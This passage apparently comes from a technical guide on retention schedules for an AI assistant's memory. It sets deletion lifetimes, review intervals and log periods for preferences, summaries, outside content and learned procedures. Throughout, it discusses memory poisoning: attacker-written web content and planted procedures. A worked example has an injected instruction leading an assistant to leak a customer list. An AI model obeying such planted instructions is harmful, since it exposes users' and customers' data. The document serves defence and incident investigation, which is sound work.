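| Event | Agent memory | Sealed copy | Log without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry reaches its age limit | Delete it | Keep it until the log period ends | Keep it until the log period ends |
| User requests erasure | Delete it and everything derived from it | Destroy it unless an exception applies | Keep only what the operator can justify |
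| Operator suspects an attack | Quarantine it | Keep it until the investigation ends | Keep it until the investigation ends |
| Legal duty to preserve begins | Remove it once a complete copy is secure | Keep it until the duty ends | Keep it until the duty ends |

Each sealed copy needs its own key, so that destroying the key makes the copy and any backups of it unreadable. If a user requests erasure while a lawsuit requires preservation, the operator may have to keep the sealed copy, restrict access to it and destroy it when the case ends. Lawyers should make that decision and confirm that a sealed copy is enough, because a court may also want the surrounding conversation.

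### An illustrative schedule for a company assistant

Suppose a company assistant remembers its users' preferences, summarises their conversations, reads outside email and websites, and learns procedures. In this schedule, each log period starts when a memory entry is deleted, and the log includes a sealed copy of the entry's text.

| Class of entry | Lifetime | Review | Log period after deletion |
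|---|---|---|---|
| User-confirmed preferences | 365 days from the last confirmation | Every 90 days, by the user | 180 days |
| Automatic summaries | 30 days from the oldest source | Weekly, by a model | 180 days |
| Content from outside sources | 1 day | No scheduled review, but alerts on writes | 365 days |
| Learned procedures | 180 days, renewable only after a new test | Before first use, then monthly, by staff | 365 days after the last derived procedure is gone |

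**User-confirmed preferences** are kept longest because they stay useful and rarely come from outsiders. The assistant asks before deleting one so the user doesn't lose it without knowing. The 90-day review could catch preferences confirmed by mistake, but it should show only those that could cause an outside action, to avoid tiring people. The log should be kept for 180 days to show how and when the user confirmed a preference, in case a dispute arises after its deletion.

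Automatic summaries go stale faster, and nobody approves them. If the need for them halves every week, the 30-day limit prevents about 5% of later uses. A weekly review that catches 90% of bad entries removes them after 4.3 days on average, according to the delay formula. The 180-day log allows five months to notice harm and one month to investigate.

Content from outside sources has the shortest lifetime because an attacker can write it directly. If deletion runs once a night, an entry can last up to two days. The exposure formula gives a malicious entry just under a 10% chance of acting in that time, assuming an average of one session a day, at random times, and a 5% chance that each session activates the entry. If the chance per session is 20%, the total rises to about a third, so the assistant still needs limits on outgoing requests. A weekly reviewer would miss most of these entries,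 so the schedule relies on alerts. The log lasts a year because it soon becomes the only evidence of the most likely route of attack. This rule will also delete the assistant's notes during research that takes a week. The assistant could read the page again, which might bring an injection back, or ask the user to confirm the few facts it needs.

Learned procedures take effort to rebuild and can do a lot of damage if an attacker plants them. Shang and colleagues' results support checking them before first use. Monthly reviews can catch procedures that pass the first check but later cause failures. The 180-day limit forces a new test even if the agent uses a procedure every day, and the long log lets staff trace any procedures derived from it.

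A summary that contains outside content, such as the Unit 42 travel summary, belongs in the one-day class. This rule could affect many summaries. If 5% of turns contain outside content, spread at random, the survival formula implies that 68% of summaries covering 22 turns would include some, compared with 19% of summaries covering four turns. Outside content tends to cluster, so the real shares would be lower, but summaries covering fewer turns would still let the assistant keep more of what the user said.

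No study supports the specific lifetimes, review intervals or log periods in this schedule. The one-week half-life, the 90% detection rate and the five-month delay before someone notices harm are also assumptions. The 5% activation rate is optimistic, since Yang and colleagues measured higher rates even with an untuned payload. A company should replace all these figures with its own measurements and check the log periods against its legal duties.

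Suppose the assistant stores an instruction from a malicious website on 1 March, leaks a customer list on 2 March and deletes the entry that night. In August, a customer reports suspicious calls. Under this schedule, investigators can open the sealed copy, identify the website and find other employees whose assistants read it. If the log had expired with the memory, they would find neither the instruction nor its source. If the user had had the text erased in May, investigators could still identify the website from a log without text, but they could not learn what the instruction told the assistant to do.
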